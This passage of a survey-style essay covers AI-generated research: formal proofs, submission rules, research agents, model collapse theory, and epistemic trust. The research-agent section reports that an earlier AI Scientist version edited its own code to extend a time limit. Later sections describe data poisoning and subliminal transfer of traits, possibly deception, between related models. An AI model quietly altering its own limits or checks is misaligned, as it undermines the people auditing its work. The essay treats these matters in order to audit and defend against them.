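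The Lean files can't show who found a proof first or whether one model had access to the other's work. A trusted timestamp and a log of each run would be much better evidence for both. The files also don't show where the ideas came from. They list the library theorems that each proof uses, but a model trained on decades of papers about the permanent may have taken its main idea from a paper that the files don't mention. AGMAI would make companies search the literature for related ideas and cite them even if the model found them independently, which is roughly what mathematicians expect of each other.

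### Who understands the argument

A correct proof that nobody understands is still an odd addition to the scholarly record. Under the old norm, as AGMAI describes it, authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take responsibility for it. AGMAI would apply the same norm to an AI-generated proof that a mathematician understands. If nobody understands the proof, it asks the company to pay for workshops and other help until somebody does.

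The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) went further and rejected the claim that OpenAI's release advanced the subject. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it wrote. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) found this complaint absurd and imagined the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking who had requested Ramanujan's strange identities. Aaronson still wants to keep human understanding central, partly because people who understood the ideas in the papers could use them in new ways.

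He is right that a theorem's value doesn't depend on who proved it. But Ramanujan could answer Hardy's letters, and when a single prompt produces a paper, there may be nobody who can answer questions about it.

Two institutions have changed their rules in ways that don't require knowing where a paper came from. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap and said that submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more thin papers. At two papers a month, one person would need 30 years to submit OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. But the limit applies to each submitter, not to the total, so co-authors can take turns. Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152.

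STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, addresses understanding more directly by requiring a video with each 2027 submission in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit up to five papers, which are public from the start and carry their names. Authors and reviewers may use AI. The programme committee explains the rules by saying that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Despite these rules, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice the number in either of the two previous years.

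Asking for a video is sensible, but it is weak evidence, because an author can read out a script that an LLM wrote and reviewers can't question her. A ten-minute conversation would be a better test, though reviewers could hardly hold 1,665 of them. Publishing the submissions may do more good, because colleagues can now see who submitted an empty paper.

### Kretschmer's case for disclosure

In *On AI Disclosures*, the computer scientist William Kretschmer (2026) thinks journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should also require authors to explain in detail what they used AI for. He came to see this as urgent while helping to select papers for SODA 2027, a conference on algorithms.

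Of the 42 papers one SODA reviewer had to review, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of these were easy to spot. Experts had scored one of the others well after reading its first few pages, which were polished, but its later proofs had no substance. SODA's rules let committee members choose whether to read past the tenth page. Another submission came from people who admitted that they had never read it. They were testing whether generated papers could get past referees, and planned to train their model on the referees' comments.

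SODA already required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer found the rule too vague. People who broke it were rarely punished, and only a few honest authors gave enough detail to be useful. His own essay opens with a more useful disclosure, in which he names the model, lists four tasks it helped with and states that he wrote all the text himself.

The opposing view is that once the kernel has accepted a proof and an expert has confirmed the statement, a declaration about AI adds nothing to the case for the theorem and may prejudice a referee against good work. Authors who lie will also lie in the declaration, and the people who submitted a paper they hadn't read might have ticked any box, whether or not it was accurate.

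For a fully formal result, this argument is correct about truth. Formal checking would also have dealt with Kretschmer's worst cases better than his own remedy, because a kernel rejects an empty proof however polished its first pages are. But most papers still have no Lean code, and their correctness is hard to establish without expert review, as OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged about its own model's attempts. Good prose is no longer evidence that an author has worked through the details, so a referee with 42 papers benefits from knowing which proofs a person has read to the end.

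Most journals' forms ask whether authors used AI, which does little to distinguish papers because nearly everyone will soon answer yes. In mathematics, it would be more useful to ask who has read the whole proof, whether there is formal code for the main theorem, and who compared that code with the prose. An author could still lie, but these questions concern her own work, so a colleague could expose the lie by asking her a few questions about the proof.

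### Why an experiment is different

Lean can also check a calculation from the heart-drug trial, in which 20 of 1,000 patients on the drug and 40 of 1,000 on placebo had heart attacks:

```
example : (20 / 1000 : ℚ) = (1 / 2) * (40 / 1000) := by norm_num
```

The kernel accepts this, so the risk in one group is half the risk in the other if the counts are right. But the code doesn't show how many patients had heart attacks, and the kernel would also accept the corrected result, that 35/1000 is seven eighths of 40/1000.

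A proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, given the definitions and earlier theorems, but an experimental paper describes events that a reader cannot verify from the text alone. Retraction Watch reports that a Princeton student said she had not conducted the experiments described in her paper, which has since been retracted.

Failed attempts also affect proofs and experiments differently. OpenAI's model failed on more than 3,600 problems, but those failures don't make its correct proofs any less valid. Now suppose an AI system tests 20 useless drugs and reports as a success any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false success is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the system publishes only that result, the paper can mislead even if every line is accurate. Readers of an experiment therefore need a record of the attempts left out of the paper.

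### A system that runs the whole study

Computer experiments fall somewhere between proofs and drug trials in how easily a reader can check them, because anyone with the code, the data and a fast enough machine can repeat them. Most AI systems that carry out research from idea to manuscript do experiments of this kind. Yamada, Lange and colleagues describe an early one, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025).

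The system proposes an idea and searches the literature to see whether the idea is new. It then writes code for an experiment, runs it, and tries many variations, dropping those that fail and extending the promising ones. Finally, it draws the graphs and writes the paper. With the organisers' consent, the team sent three of the system's papers to a workshop at a machine-learning conference in 2025. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it before publication as planned.

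People had picked those three papers from a larger number the system had written. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but one success in three overstates how often the system writes an acceptable paper. The system also made mistakes an expert would notice, such as crediting a well-known type of neural network to the wrong source. An earlier version sometimes edited its own code to extend a time limit when an experiment ran too long.

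Newer systems have surely improved on this one, but a reader would need much the same records from any of them:

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The papers the system retrieved before choosing its idea | An old idea presented as new |
| Every run, including failed and abandoned ones | A lucky result picked from many |
| The code exactly as it ran, with any changes the system made to it | A changed time limit or a quietly altered test |
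| The data files and their hashes | Test data that the model had already seen in training |
| A link from each number in the paper to the run that produced it | A real number from the wrong experiment |
| The model, its version and the prompts | Instructions that steered it towards a result |
| What people chose, edited or rejected | Human selection that the paper doesn't mention |
| Later corrections to the sources and data | A conclusion that no longer holds |

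The link from each number to its run is probably the most valuable of these, because many of the unsupported numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample came from the wrong run or metric. Tiltack and colleagues describe two newer designs that include this link. ScientistOne checks a paper's claims against its sources, code and logs. LEDGER uses recordings of an agent at work to reconstruct a graph from each claim to its evidence. It keeps the original recordings and treats the graph only as an aid to auditors, which is wise because the graph is inferred and may be wrong.

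The system that does the research shouldn't keep the only log of its work. An agent that can edit its own time limit may also be able to edit that log, so the records should go to a separate machine that the agent can't change.

With those records, another laboratory could rerun a computer experiment with little need to trust the agent. For a drug trial, the same eight records could be consistent with one another but false, because an LLM can generate plausible data for 2,000 patients as easily as it can write a paper about them. A reader would still need confirmation from a hospital that treated the patients.

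## Theory and experiments on training models with generated text

Text that AI systems publish can end up in the training data for later models. *Model collapse* is the loss of variety and accuracy in successive models trained on the output of earlier ones. Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is, largely because they make different assumptions about what happens to the original data.

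### The simplest case

Suppose blood pressure in a population follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. A statistician measures $n$ people and fits a curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make her measurements most probable. She then discards the measurements, draws $n$ new values from the fitted curve, fits a second curve to those, and repeats.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sample mean sits in the middle of the sample, closer to the points than the true mean usually is, so the result is slightly too small on average:

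$$E[\hat\sigma^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

With $n=100$, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round. After 100 rounds, $0.99^{100}$ of it remains, or about 37%.

The median run keeps only about 13% of the original variance, less than the average, because a few runs in which the variance happened to grow pull the average up. The centre of the curve also drifts, and after 100 rounds it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it began.

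Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ keeps the average variance across runs from shrinking, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance within a run still falls to zero with probability 1. The average doesn't shrink because a smaller and smaller share of runs has a larger and larger variance.

### Rare facts and minority views

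About one person in 370 has a blood pressure at least three standard deviations from the mean. If the variance fell to 37% of its original value and the mean stayed the same, the model would produce a value that extreme about once in 1.4 million draws.

Facts in a collection of text behave more like separate items than like points on a curve. Suppose one in 1,000 documents about the heart drug mentions a rare side effect, and a model learns that frequency exactly. If the model generates 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the side effect ($0.999^{1000}$), in which case a model trained only on those documents can't learn the fact. If ten in 1,000 of the original documents had mentioned it, the chance of losing it in one round would be about one in 23,000.

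A minority view can last many rounds and still disappear, because its share drifts at random. Shumailov and colleagues show that a loop of this kind always ends with a single item, and that each item's chance of being the one left equals its original share. If 95% of documents initially take one side of a dispute and 5% take the other, the minority view has a 95% chance of eventually disappearing and a 5% chance of becoming the only view.

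Larger samples greatly delay total collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed it starting. But a larger sample doesn't protect the rarest facts. If only one document in a trillion mentions the side effect, a new sample of a trillion documents still has a 37% chance of missing it.

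### The first language-model experiments

Shumailov and colleagues also tested real language models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each 64-token block of the articles, had it write the next 64 tokens, and used the results to train the next model. They continued this process for nine generations.

The researchers measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. In later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

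The later models wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also wrote some that it would never have produced. Repeated training on generated text therefore removed unusual material and introduced new errors.

The experiment by Shumailov and colleagues was harsher than ordinary practice. Each generation's text replaced the previous generation's without filtering, and the software searched for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that such cautious settings remove rare material from the generated text before the next model trains on it. In a second experiment, Shumailov and colleagues mixed in a random 10% of the original articles each round, and performance declined only slightly.

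As first printed, the paper set the wrong one of three mixing weights to zero, so that, read literally, its theory described a loop without any generated data. *Author Correction*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), fixed the symbol in *Nature* in March 2025, but a PDF downloaded from the University of Edinburgh's repository in June 2026 still had the old symbol.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

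Older web data remains available after a model is trained, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training successive models on generated text. Each model's output either replaced the previous training data or was added to all the data collected so far, including the original. The language models had 9 million to 125 million parameters and were trained on short children's stories. Test error rose with each round when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

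The accumulating models also had more data, which might have explained the difference. To check, the team discarded the original stories but let the generated set grow to the same size. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

The mathematics of a simple linear model explains all three results. When data accumulate in equal batches, the newest batch makes up only $1/i$ of the pool in round $i$, so its random error adds about $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The total stays finite however many rounds there are:

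$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\frac1{16}+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

Replacement adds 1 every round, so the total grows without limit. A growing but wholly generated set adds $1/i$ in round $i$, so its total also grows without limit, but very slowly. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name from the sum for accumulation, which adds $1/i^2$ in round $i$. In the blood-pressure example, accumulation would keep about 98% of the expected variance forever, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacement.

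This result depends on the original data staying in the pool and on developers training on all of it. It also concerns average error, which can stay level while rare material disappears. In a test on face images, error still rose slowly under accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The language experiment has a further weakness, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories. It therefore measured drift from a generated collection, and human writing is more varied than stories at a kindergarten reading level.

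Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one study, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues expect future models' average performance to hold up but think some rare data will be lost, though they can't say how much. Schaeffer was also a joint first author of the accumulation study, so this is not an independent assessment of it.

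*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, finding that harm generally persists unless the generated share of the training data shrinks to zero. It analyses a single round of training in which part of the data comes from a fixed, faulty source, and compares the result with training on real data alone. The two findings are compatible because a developer who accumulates data can avoid a runaway decline and still have a worse model than real data alone would have produced.

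### Results since 2025

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the original data become a vanishing share of the pool. Their proof requires that the model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters and that each round supply enough samples. They also constructed cases that don't meet these conditions, in which the first model is excellent but the second can be badly wrong, even though the original data remain in the pool. They believe neural networks roughly meet the conditions, which is plausible, but they did not prove it.

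Image models can fail in a way that these measures miss. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on pictures generated by earlier models made new images at first, but within several rounds could only copy their training data. Shi, Wu and colleagues argue that variance usually shrinks too slowly to matter in practice, but the pictures form small clusters much sooner. Choosing a more varied subset of the training data for each round slowed the decline.

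None of this quite matches a developer's situation in 2026, because each new crawl of the web brings in fresh human writing together with generated text, and nobody can reliably separate them. In November, Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, solved this case for Gaussian data. Their loop starts with real samples. In round $t$ it adds a batch of $b_t$ samples, of which a share $\alpha_t$ comes from the current model and the rest from the real distribution. The new model is a fit to the whole pool, without labels. The estimates converge to the truth if, and only if,

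$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{b_t}{N_{t+1}}=\infty$$

where $N_{t+1}$ is the size of the pool after the batch arrives. Each term is the share of the pool that consists of real data from that round. With equal batches, $b_t/N_{t+1}$ falls like $1/t$. If 1% of every batch is real, the terms fall like $0.01/t$, their sum grows forever, and the model eventually recovers the truth. If the real share itself falls like $1/\sqrt t$, the sum is finite and some error always remains. A share that falls like $1/\ln t$ is just slow enough.

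"Eventually" can be a very long time, however. Turgeman and Tirer found a sharp change when half of the new data is generated.

| Generated share of new data | Data needed to halve the squared error | What perfect labels would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 times as much | Nothing |
| 25% | 2 times as much | 1.5 times as much data |
| 75% | 4 times as much | A gain that keeps growing as data accumulate |
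| 90% | 32 times as much | The same, and about 1,000-fold at a million samples |
| 99% | About $10^{15}$ times as much | The same, but slower to appear because so little is real |

When less than half of the new data is generated, identifying the real samples has a limited benefit. The paper's equations imply that, in the long run, it is equivalent to having $(1-\alpha)/(1-2\alpha)$ times as much data, where $\alpha$ is the generated fraction, or 1.5 times as much when a quarter is generated. The benefit has no upper limit when more than half is generated.

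The last row also helps explain an apparent contradiction. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that adding a small, fixed proportion of real data doesn't stop collapse, while the new criterion implies that any fixed proportion is enough. With 1% real data, halving the error takes $10^{15}$ times as much data, so a developer would hardly notice the difference between such slow improvement and collapse.

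Turgeman and Tirer also trained image models, and the results mostly followed the theory. But when the generated share was large, the images eventually stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict. A model of a Gaussian also has only a mean and a covariance to learn, and no isolated facts. Labels could therefore be valuable for preserving such facts even where generated text is a small minority.

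Provenance labels matter least when someone can check the content directly. A developer who trains a model on machine-checked proofs has little reason to care which ones a person wrote. Barzilai and Shamir cite several studies in which even slight ground-truth feedback greatly reduced the risk of model collapse.

### How much of the web is generated

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models, across 71 snapshots since January 2019. They ran one detector on every page and a second on the English pages, then corrected for false positives and false negatives, letting the error rates vary by language, type of site and length of text.

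The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was lower on sites with high PageRank scores, which a site gets if many other high-scoring sites link to it.

| Tier of sites | Examples | Pages with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most central | Wikimedia, the Internet Archive, the European Union | 11.6% |
| Least central | A rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service, a hair salon | 27.5% |

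The gap hardly changed when the team compared pages of similar language, length and type of domain. The two least central of the six tiers held about 70% of the pages and accounted for 79% of the increase since 2021.

The estimates for 2019, when very little such text can have existed, ranged from 0.8% to 4.9% across tiers. The correction therefore probably left some false positives, but far too few to explain the 2026 figures.

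The 24% share is only loosely comparable to the threshold of one half, so it doesn't show that labels are still of little value. A snapshot includes pages from before ChatGPT, so the generated share of *new* pages is probably higher than 24%. On the other hand, a page counts even if an LLM only edited it, and such a page can contain as much new information as any other. Developers also select and weight their sources, and their mix may be very different from the web as a whole. For example, they may rely heavily on scholarly papers, and most recent papers in biomedicine show signs of LLM help. If the overall share kept rising at its recent rate, it would reach one half around the end of 2029.

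### Copies that count as evidence

Generated text can do harm well before any model collapses, even if no one trains a model on it. An AI system that searches for documents while it answers can count copies of one finding as separate findings.

Suppose a trial of a heart drug is three times as likely to report a benefit if the drug works as if it doesn't. Four independent trials that all report a benefit multiply the odds that it works by $3^4$, or 81. One trial and three AI-written summaries of it multiply the odds by only 3. A system that retrieves all four documents and treats them as independent will be far too confident, even if every summary is accurate. Three generated documents are enough to cause this error, so it hardly depends on the overall share of generated text on the web.

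Publication bias makes the problem worse, because journals are more likely to publish a positive result than a failure. *Dead Science Walking* measures this with a *null result gap*, the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful minus the share that hold up. It estimates a gap of 56 percentage points in psychology, where papers present about 92% of hypotheses as successful and the replication rate is 36%. The paper describes these figures as rough, and they come from a field whose failures are unusually well documented.

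Retrieval can widen the gap because a question about whether a treatment works tends to resemble the abstracts that report that it does. For example, a large replication across many laboratories found little support for ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. A system that retrieved only the earlier papers would find consistent support for the idea and might propose new studies based on it. If it then wrote those studies up, the next system would find still more apparent support. AI answers that draw on retracted papers add to the problem.

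*Dead Science Walking* estimates that retrieval, writing and automated review together amplify the bias 2.18 times. Some amplification is believable, but its size is a guess, because the paper multiplies three assumed factors (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2) that other research suggested but nobody measured in a working system.

### Poisoned data

In *data poisoning*, someone plants material in training data to make a model worse or make it misbehave in chosen circumstances. Xie and Hu distinguish this from model collapse, which needs no attacker. Developers who train on public text from unknown sources are especially exposed.

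Meaningless text can pass some of the filters used to build training collections. Some website owners use software called Nepenthes to trap crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found one such page in FineWeb, a public training collection built from Common Crawl. The page contained phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", and FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. The score was correct because the words were English and the filter tests only for language.

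One page of nonsense among billions won't damage a model. A reconstruction of FineWeb's filters also let through only 3% of the archived maze pages. But a well-written false claim would be harder to filter out than nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* concludes that developers need to check either the content or its source.

### Subliminal learning

Even checking the content of generated data may not show what another model will learn from it. In *subliminal learning*, a model passes a trait to a second model through data that seem unrelated to that trait. Xie and Hu describe an experiment in which researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. A "student" model fine-tuned on those data acquired the same preference, even after the researchers had filtered the data for correct formatting. The effect also appeared with computer code and written-out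 reasoning.

The trait did not appear in the student when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that statistical patterns in the data transmit the trait only between closely related models, so a person reading the data would see nothing wrong. A tendency to deceive might spread in the same way as a harmless liking for owls.

The label "AI-generated" is not specific enough for this risk. The developer needs to know which model produced the data, which base model that model came from and how it was modified. A company that trains a new model on an older one's output can usually find this in its own files. Text from the open web comes from many models and is rarely labeled with its source model, though the mixture may dilute any one model's influence. Xie and Hu call for research on whether such traits persist through several rounds.

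### Keeping the old data

One remedy is to preserve text written before ChatGPT. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* warns of a "first mover advantage" for companies that collected the web early. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the leading laboratories already have such collections and don't need to do anything more. Outsiders also have some access to older text, since Visokay's team could still use Common Crawl's snapshots from 2019.

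Pre-2022 collections contain some machine-written text, including spam and bot-written Wikipedia articles, but their main drawback is their age. Under Turgeman and Tirer's theory, if a developer keeps the original data but never adds fresh human data, the error stays bounded but never shrinks to zero. An old collection also lacks later discoveries, corrections and retractions.

Old collections of text are more useful as a reference than as a model's only training data. A developer can mix them with newer text, or use them to test whether a new model can still reproduce rare facts that an earlier one could. These uses require a trustworthy date, so whoever keeps a collection should publish a timestamped hash of it.

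### Filtering by source

Developers can also filter new text. Favouring central sites would reduce the share of generated text, according to Visokay's figures, but it would also remove many personal pages and small organisations' sites that may be the only source for a local fact. Developers can also filter using detectors and watermarks, though both have limits.

An imperfect filter can still help. Suppose a detector catches 80% of generated pages and wrongly discards 1% of human ones. It would reduce a generated share of 24% to about 6%. If 90% of new pages were generated, the filter would reduce that share only to about 65%. Even so, in Turgeman and Tirer's model, a developer would then need less than three times as much data to halve the error, compared with 32 times as much without the filter.

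That calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are spread evenly. If it mostly discards human writing in an unusual style, the filter removes the material that is at risk. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved an extreme version of this in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. A hospital, for example, might keep only the generated patient records that most resemble its own patients. Each round favours typical cases, and in Qiao's model the variance eventually falls to zero even though the hospital keeps all its original data. Selection alone can therefore undo the protection that accumulation provides. Qiao and colleagues had better results when several institutions combined their reference data without exchanging the raw records.

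Developers also need to judge whether a collection is safe before they train on it. Studies have described collapse in detail, but *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that none gives a procedure for making this judgement about an unlabelled collection.

### Training corpus cards

A *training corpus card* is a short public description of the data behind a model. *Dead Science Walking* wants disclosure of training data to be mandatory for AI systems that do science, together with databases of null results that such systems can learn from. To address the risks above, a card would have to include

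- the dates on which the developer collected each source,
- the estimated share of generated text, and how the developer estimated it,
- the models that produced any deliberately generated data, and their base models,
- the filters, and what they removed by language and type of site, and
- how the developer handled retractions, corrections and null results.

Writing a card costs little compared with training a model, and most of the information should already exist in the developer's files. Outsiders can't verify the card while the data remain private, but an auditor with access to the data could.

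A card describes a whole collection, so it can't show where a model learned that the drug halves the risk of heart attack. The collection date is probably the card's most useful line for that purpose, because a user can check from it whether the data could include the trial's corrected count.

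## Arguments and experiments on readers' epistemic autonomy

*Epistemic autonomy* is a person's capacity to form and revise beliefs through her own judgement, including judgement about whom to trust. It doesn't require self-sufficiency. A user who asks a model about a heart drug couldn't repeat the drug's trial and may never read it. But before she believes the answer, she can decide how far to trust it by checking when the model's training data end, where the answer came from and how often such answers are right.

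### What scientists take on trust

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) begins with beliefs he holds without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could look into any one of these beliefs, but not all of them. He argues that such a belief is still rational if he has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons for it.

Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. A physicist who used only results she had checked herself would never reach the front of her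 field. Hardwig thinks that anyone who tried to be self-reliant about everything would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

In his argument, each person in a chain can trust the next, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. Chains that include AI text may not meet this condition. The reader of the drug review trusts its author, who trusted an LLM's summary. Nobody at the end of that chain has evidence that the drug halves the risk for everyone, because the investigators tested it only on people over 60. The reader's belief is therefore unsupported, even though her trust may be perfectly reasonable.

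Hardwig also concludes that laypeople generally shouldn't make up their own minds on matters where experts have a view. He allows exceptions if the expert is dishonest or has an interest in the outcome. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the expert's colleagues, who can test the argument itself.

### When to defer

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) also defends deference, but she thinks it is compatible with autonomy, which she distinguishes from self-reliance. On her account, a person is justified in deferring if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. She should then replace her own reasons with the authority's belief instead of adding it to them. A patient who defers to her cardiologist about the drug would stop counting her brother's bad experience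 with it as a separate reason.

*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) objects that this replacement gives odd results when the two people already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. Baril, in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book, disputes the earlier claim that people who trust their own faculties must also trust other people's. Zagzebski thinks self-trust is rational because it avoids inner conflict. Baril replies that this benefit gives you no reason to trust others, just as getting a cupcake for trusting yourself would give you no reason to trust Joe. These are good objections to the claim that reason obliges everyone to defer, but they are much weaker against the modest claim that a person can defer and still be using her own judgement.

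According to Baril, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so her account could include an LLM. A reader could reasonably defer to a model about drug trials if she had good reason to think it was right more often than she would be. She would need to know its record on this kind of question, since a model that gets most facts right may still omit the limits of a claim when it summarises.

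Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks Hardwig gives too little weight to the reasons a layperson can have for preferring one expert to another. He lists five possible grounds, and each depends on provenance when an LLM may have helped with the text:

| Ground for trust | What a reader of the drug review needs to know |
|---|---|
| How well the expert answers rivals' arguments | Whether the author can answer objections herself |
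| Agreement of other experts | Whether they reached the same view separately |
| Credentials | Whether the person who holds them did the work |
| Interests and biases | Who paid for the trial, and who configured the model |
| Past record | Which model wrote the summary, and how it did on similar papers |

Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. Smooth prose is now a poor sign of expertise as well.

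### Five papers and one summary

Goldman uses probability to show when agreement counts. Let $H$ be the claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two people believing it. Their agreement multiplies the odds of $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X, H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}$$

If the second person always copies the first, the second fraction is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence for the claim. The same is true if he copies her only 40% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to copy her whether the claim is true or false.

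Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the drug halves the risk for adults in general. She then finds five papers that say it does. Assume that an independent investigator is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true, and that a model's summary is too. As in the earlier example of trials and AI-written summaries, five independent papers multiply the odds by $4^5$, and five unchecked copies of one summary by only 4. But authors can also check what they copy, which changes the result:

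| How the authors got the claim | Odds multiplied by | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent investigations | 1,024 | 99.6% |
| One summary, which nobody checked | 4 | 50% |
| One summary; each author had a 10% chance of catching a false claim | 6.8 | 63% |
| One summary; each author had a 50% chance of catching a false claim | 128 | 97% |

The reader therefore needs to know how the authors checked their claims, as well as whether they used the same model. Careful checking restores most of the value of their agreement, but the last two rows assume that the checks were independent and never removed a true claim. If all five authors compared the summary with the same flawed trial, they would probably miss the same errors.

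The philosopher Barnett proposes a related test, which is whether someone could have predicted the agreement. If the agreement was certain, the shared belief is only as strong as evidence as one person's belief. By this test, asking one chatbot the same question five times provides little more evidence than asking once. Asking five different chatbots may not be much better if they were trained on largely the same text.

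### Whether people notice repetition

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which people were equally confident in a conclusion whether it came from several independent sources or from repetitions of one. This result is shaky, because the one replication attempt recorded in FORRT's database entry, also titled *The Illusion of Consensus*, failed.

Later experiments suggest that people notice repetition, but slowly. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed 132 people mock social-media posts about genetically modified crops. After one post on each side, everyone saw nine more in favour, in three batches. Each of the nine cited a different expert for one group, while all nine cited the same expert for the other. Confidence rose about equally in both groups after the first batch,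 then kept rising only in the group that saw different experts. A second experiment, with 146 people and posts against the crops, gave a similar result.

Connor Desai and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which only 23% of participants consistently gave more weight to independent experts. In all these experiments the source was visible, so participants could see the same name nine times. If five papers paraphrased one chatbot's summary, nothing in them would show a reader that they share a source.

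### The provenance problem

Authors who use an LLM can also be unaware of the source of an idea. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine scholars who ask ChatGPT to develop a half-formed argument. ChatGPT writes a paragraph that closely follows a forgotten 1975 paper by Smith, which the scholars have never heard of. They publish the paragraph with light edits and don't cite Smith.

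How much they are to blame depends on how Smith's idea reached the paragraph. If they gave the model her paper and failed to read it properly, they were careless. If the model found the paper in a search, the software could have shown them the source. If the idea came from the model's training, nobody may be able to trace it. The similarity might even be a coincidence, since a single obscure paper probably has little influence on any one output. Earp and colleagues think a researcher whose paper is well known in a small field has a better claim to have been wronged, because that paper is more likely to have shaped the text.

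They treat such cases as involving two separate wrongs, because the new authors get credit they didn't earn and Smith loses credit for her work. Disclosing the use of ChatGPT, even with every prompt attached, addresses only the unearned credit.

Readers also lose something when an argument appears without its author's name. Suppose García found an error in Smith's argument in 1978, and Müller repaired the argument in 1981. A reader who sees Smith's name can find both papers. Without the name, she may accept the argument with the error still in it, or spend months rediscovering García's objection.

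Berry, in *Provenance Anxiety*, replies that complete attribution was always a myth. Scholars assemble their ideas from half-remembered reading, seminars and conversations, and nobody asks them to declare the search engine they used to find their reading. Earp and colleagues accept part of this. They describe a senior colleague who read Smith decades ago, forgot the source, and passes on her idea as advice. But they think LLMs differ because one system can pass on unattributed ideas to far more scholars, and because there is no colleague to share the blame.

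Partial attribution is useful, even though Berry is right that no bibliography could list every influence. His essay gives page numbers for the critic Roland Barthes, so a reader can check whether Barthes said what Berry attributes to him. The best practical suggestion from Earp and colleagues is to search the literature for the main idea of an AI-written passage before publishing the passage. That search could find García's objection even if the model had never seen Smith's paper.

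### Illusions of understanding

In 2024 Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned that AI could give scientists "illusions of understanding". As Mirończuk summarises their argument, researchers may believe they understand more than they do, while it becomes harder to notice that their methods, questions and viewpoints have narrowed.

The drug review's author illustrates the first danger, because she felt she knew the trial when the summary made sense to her. One remedy Mirończuk describes is to use the model as a provocateur that looks for weaknesses and counterarguments, rather than as a secretary that delivers finished reasoning.

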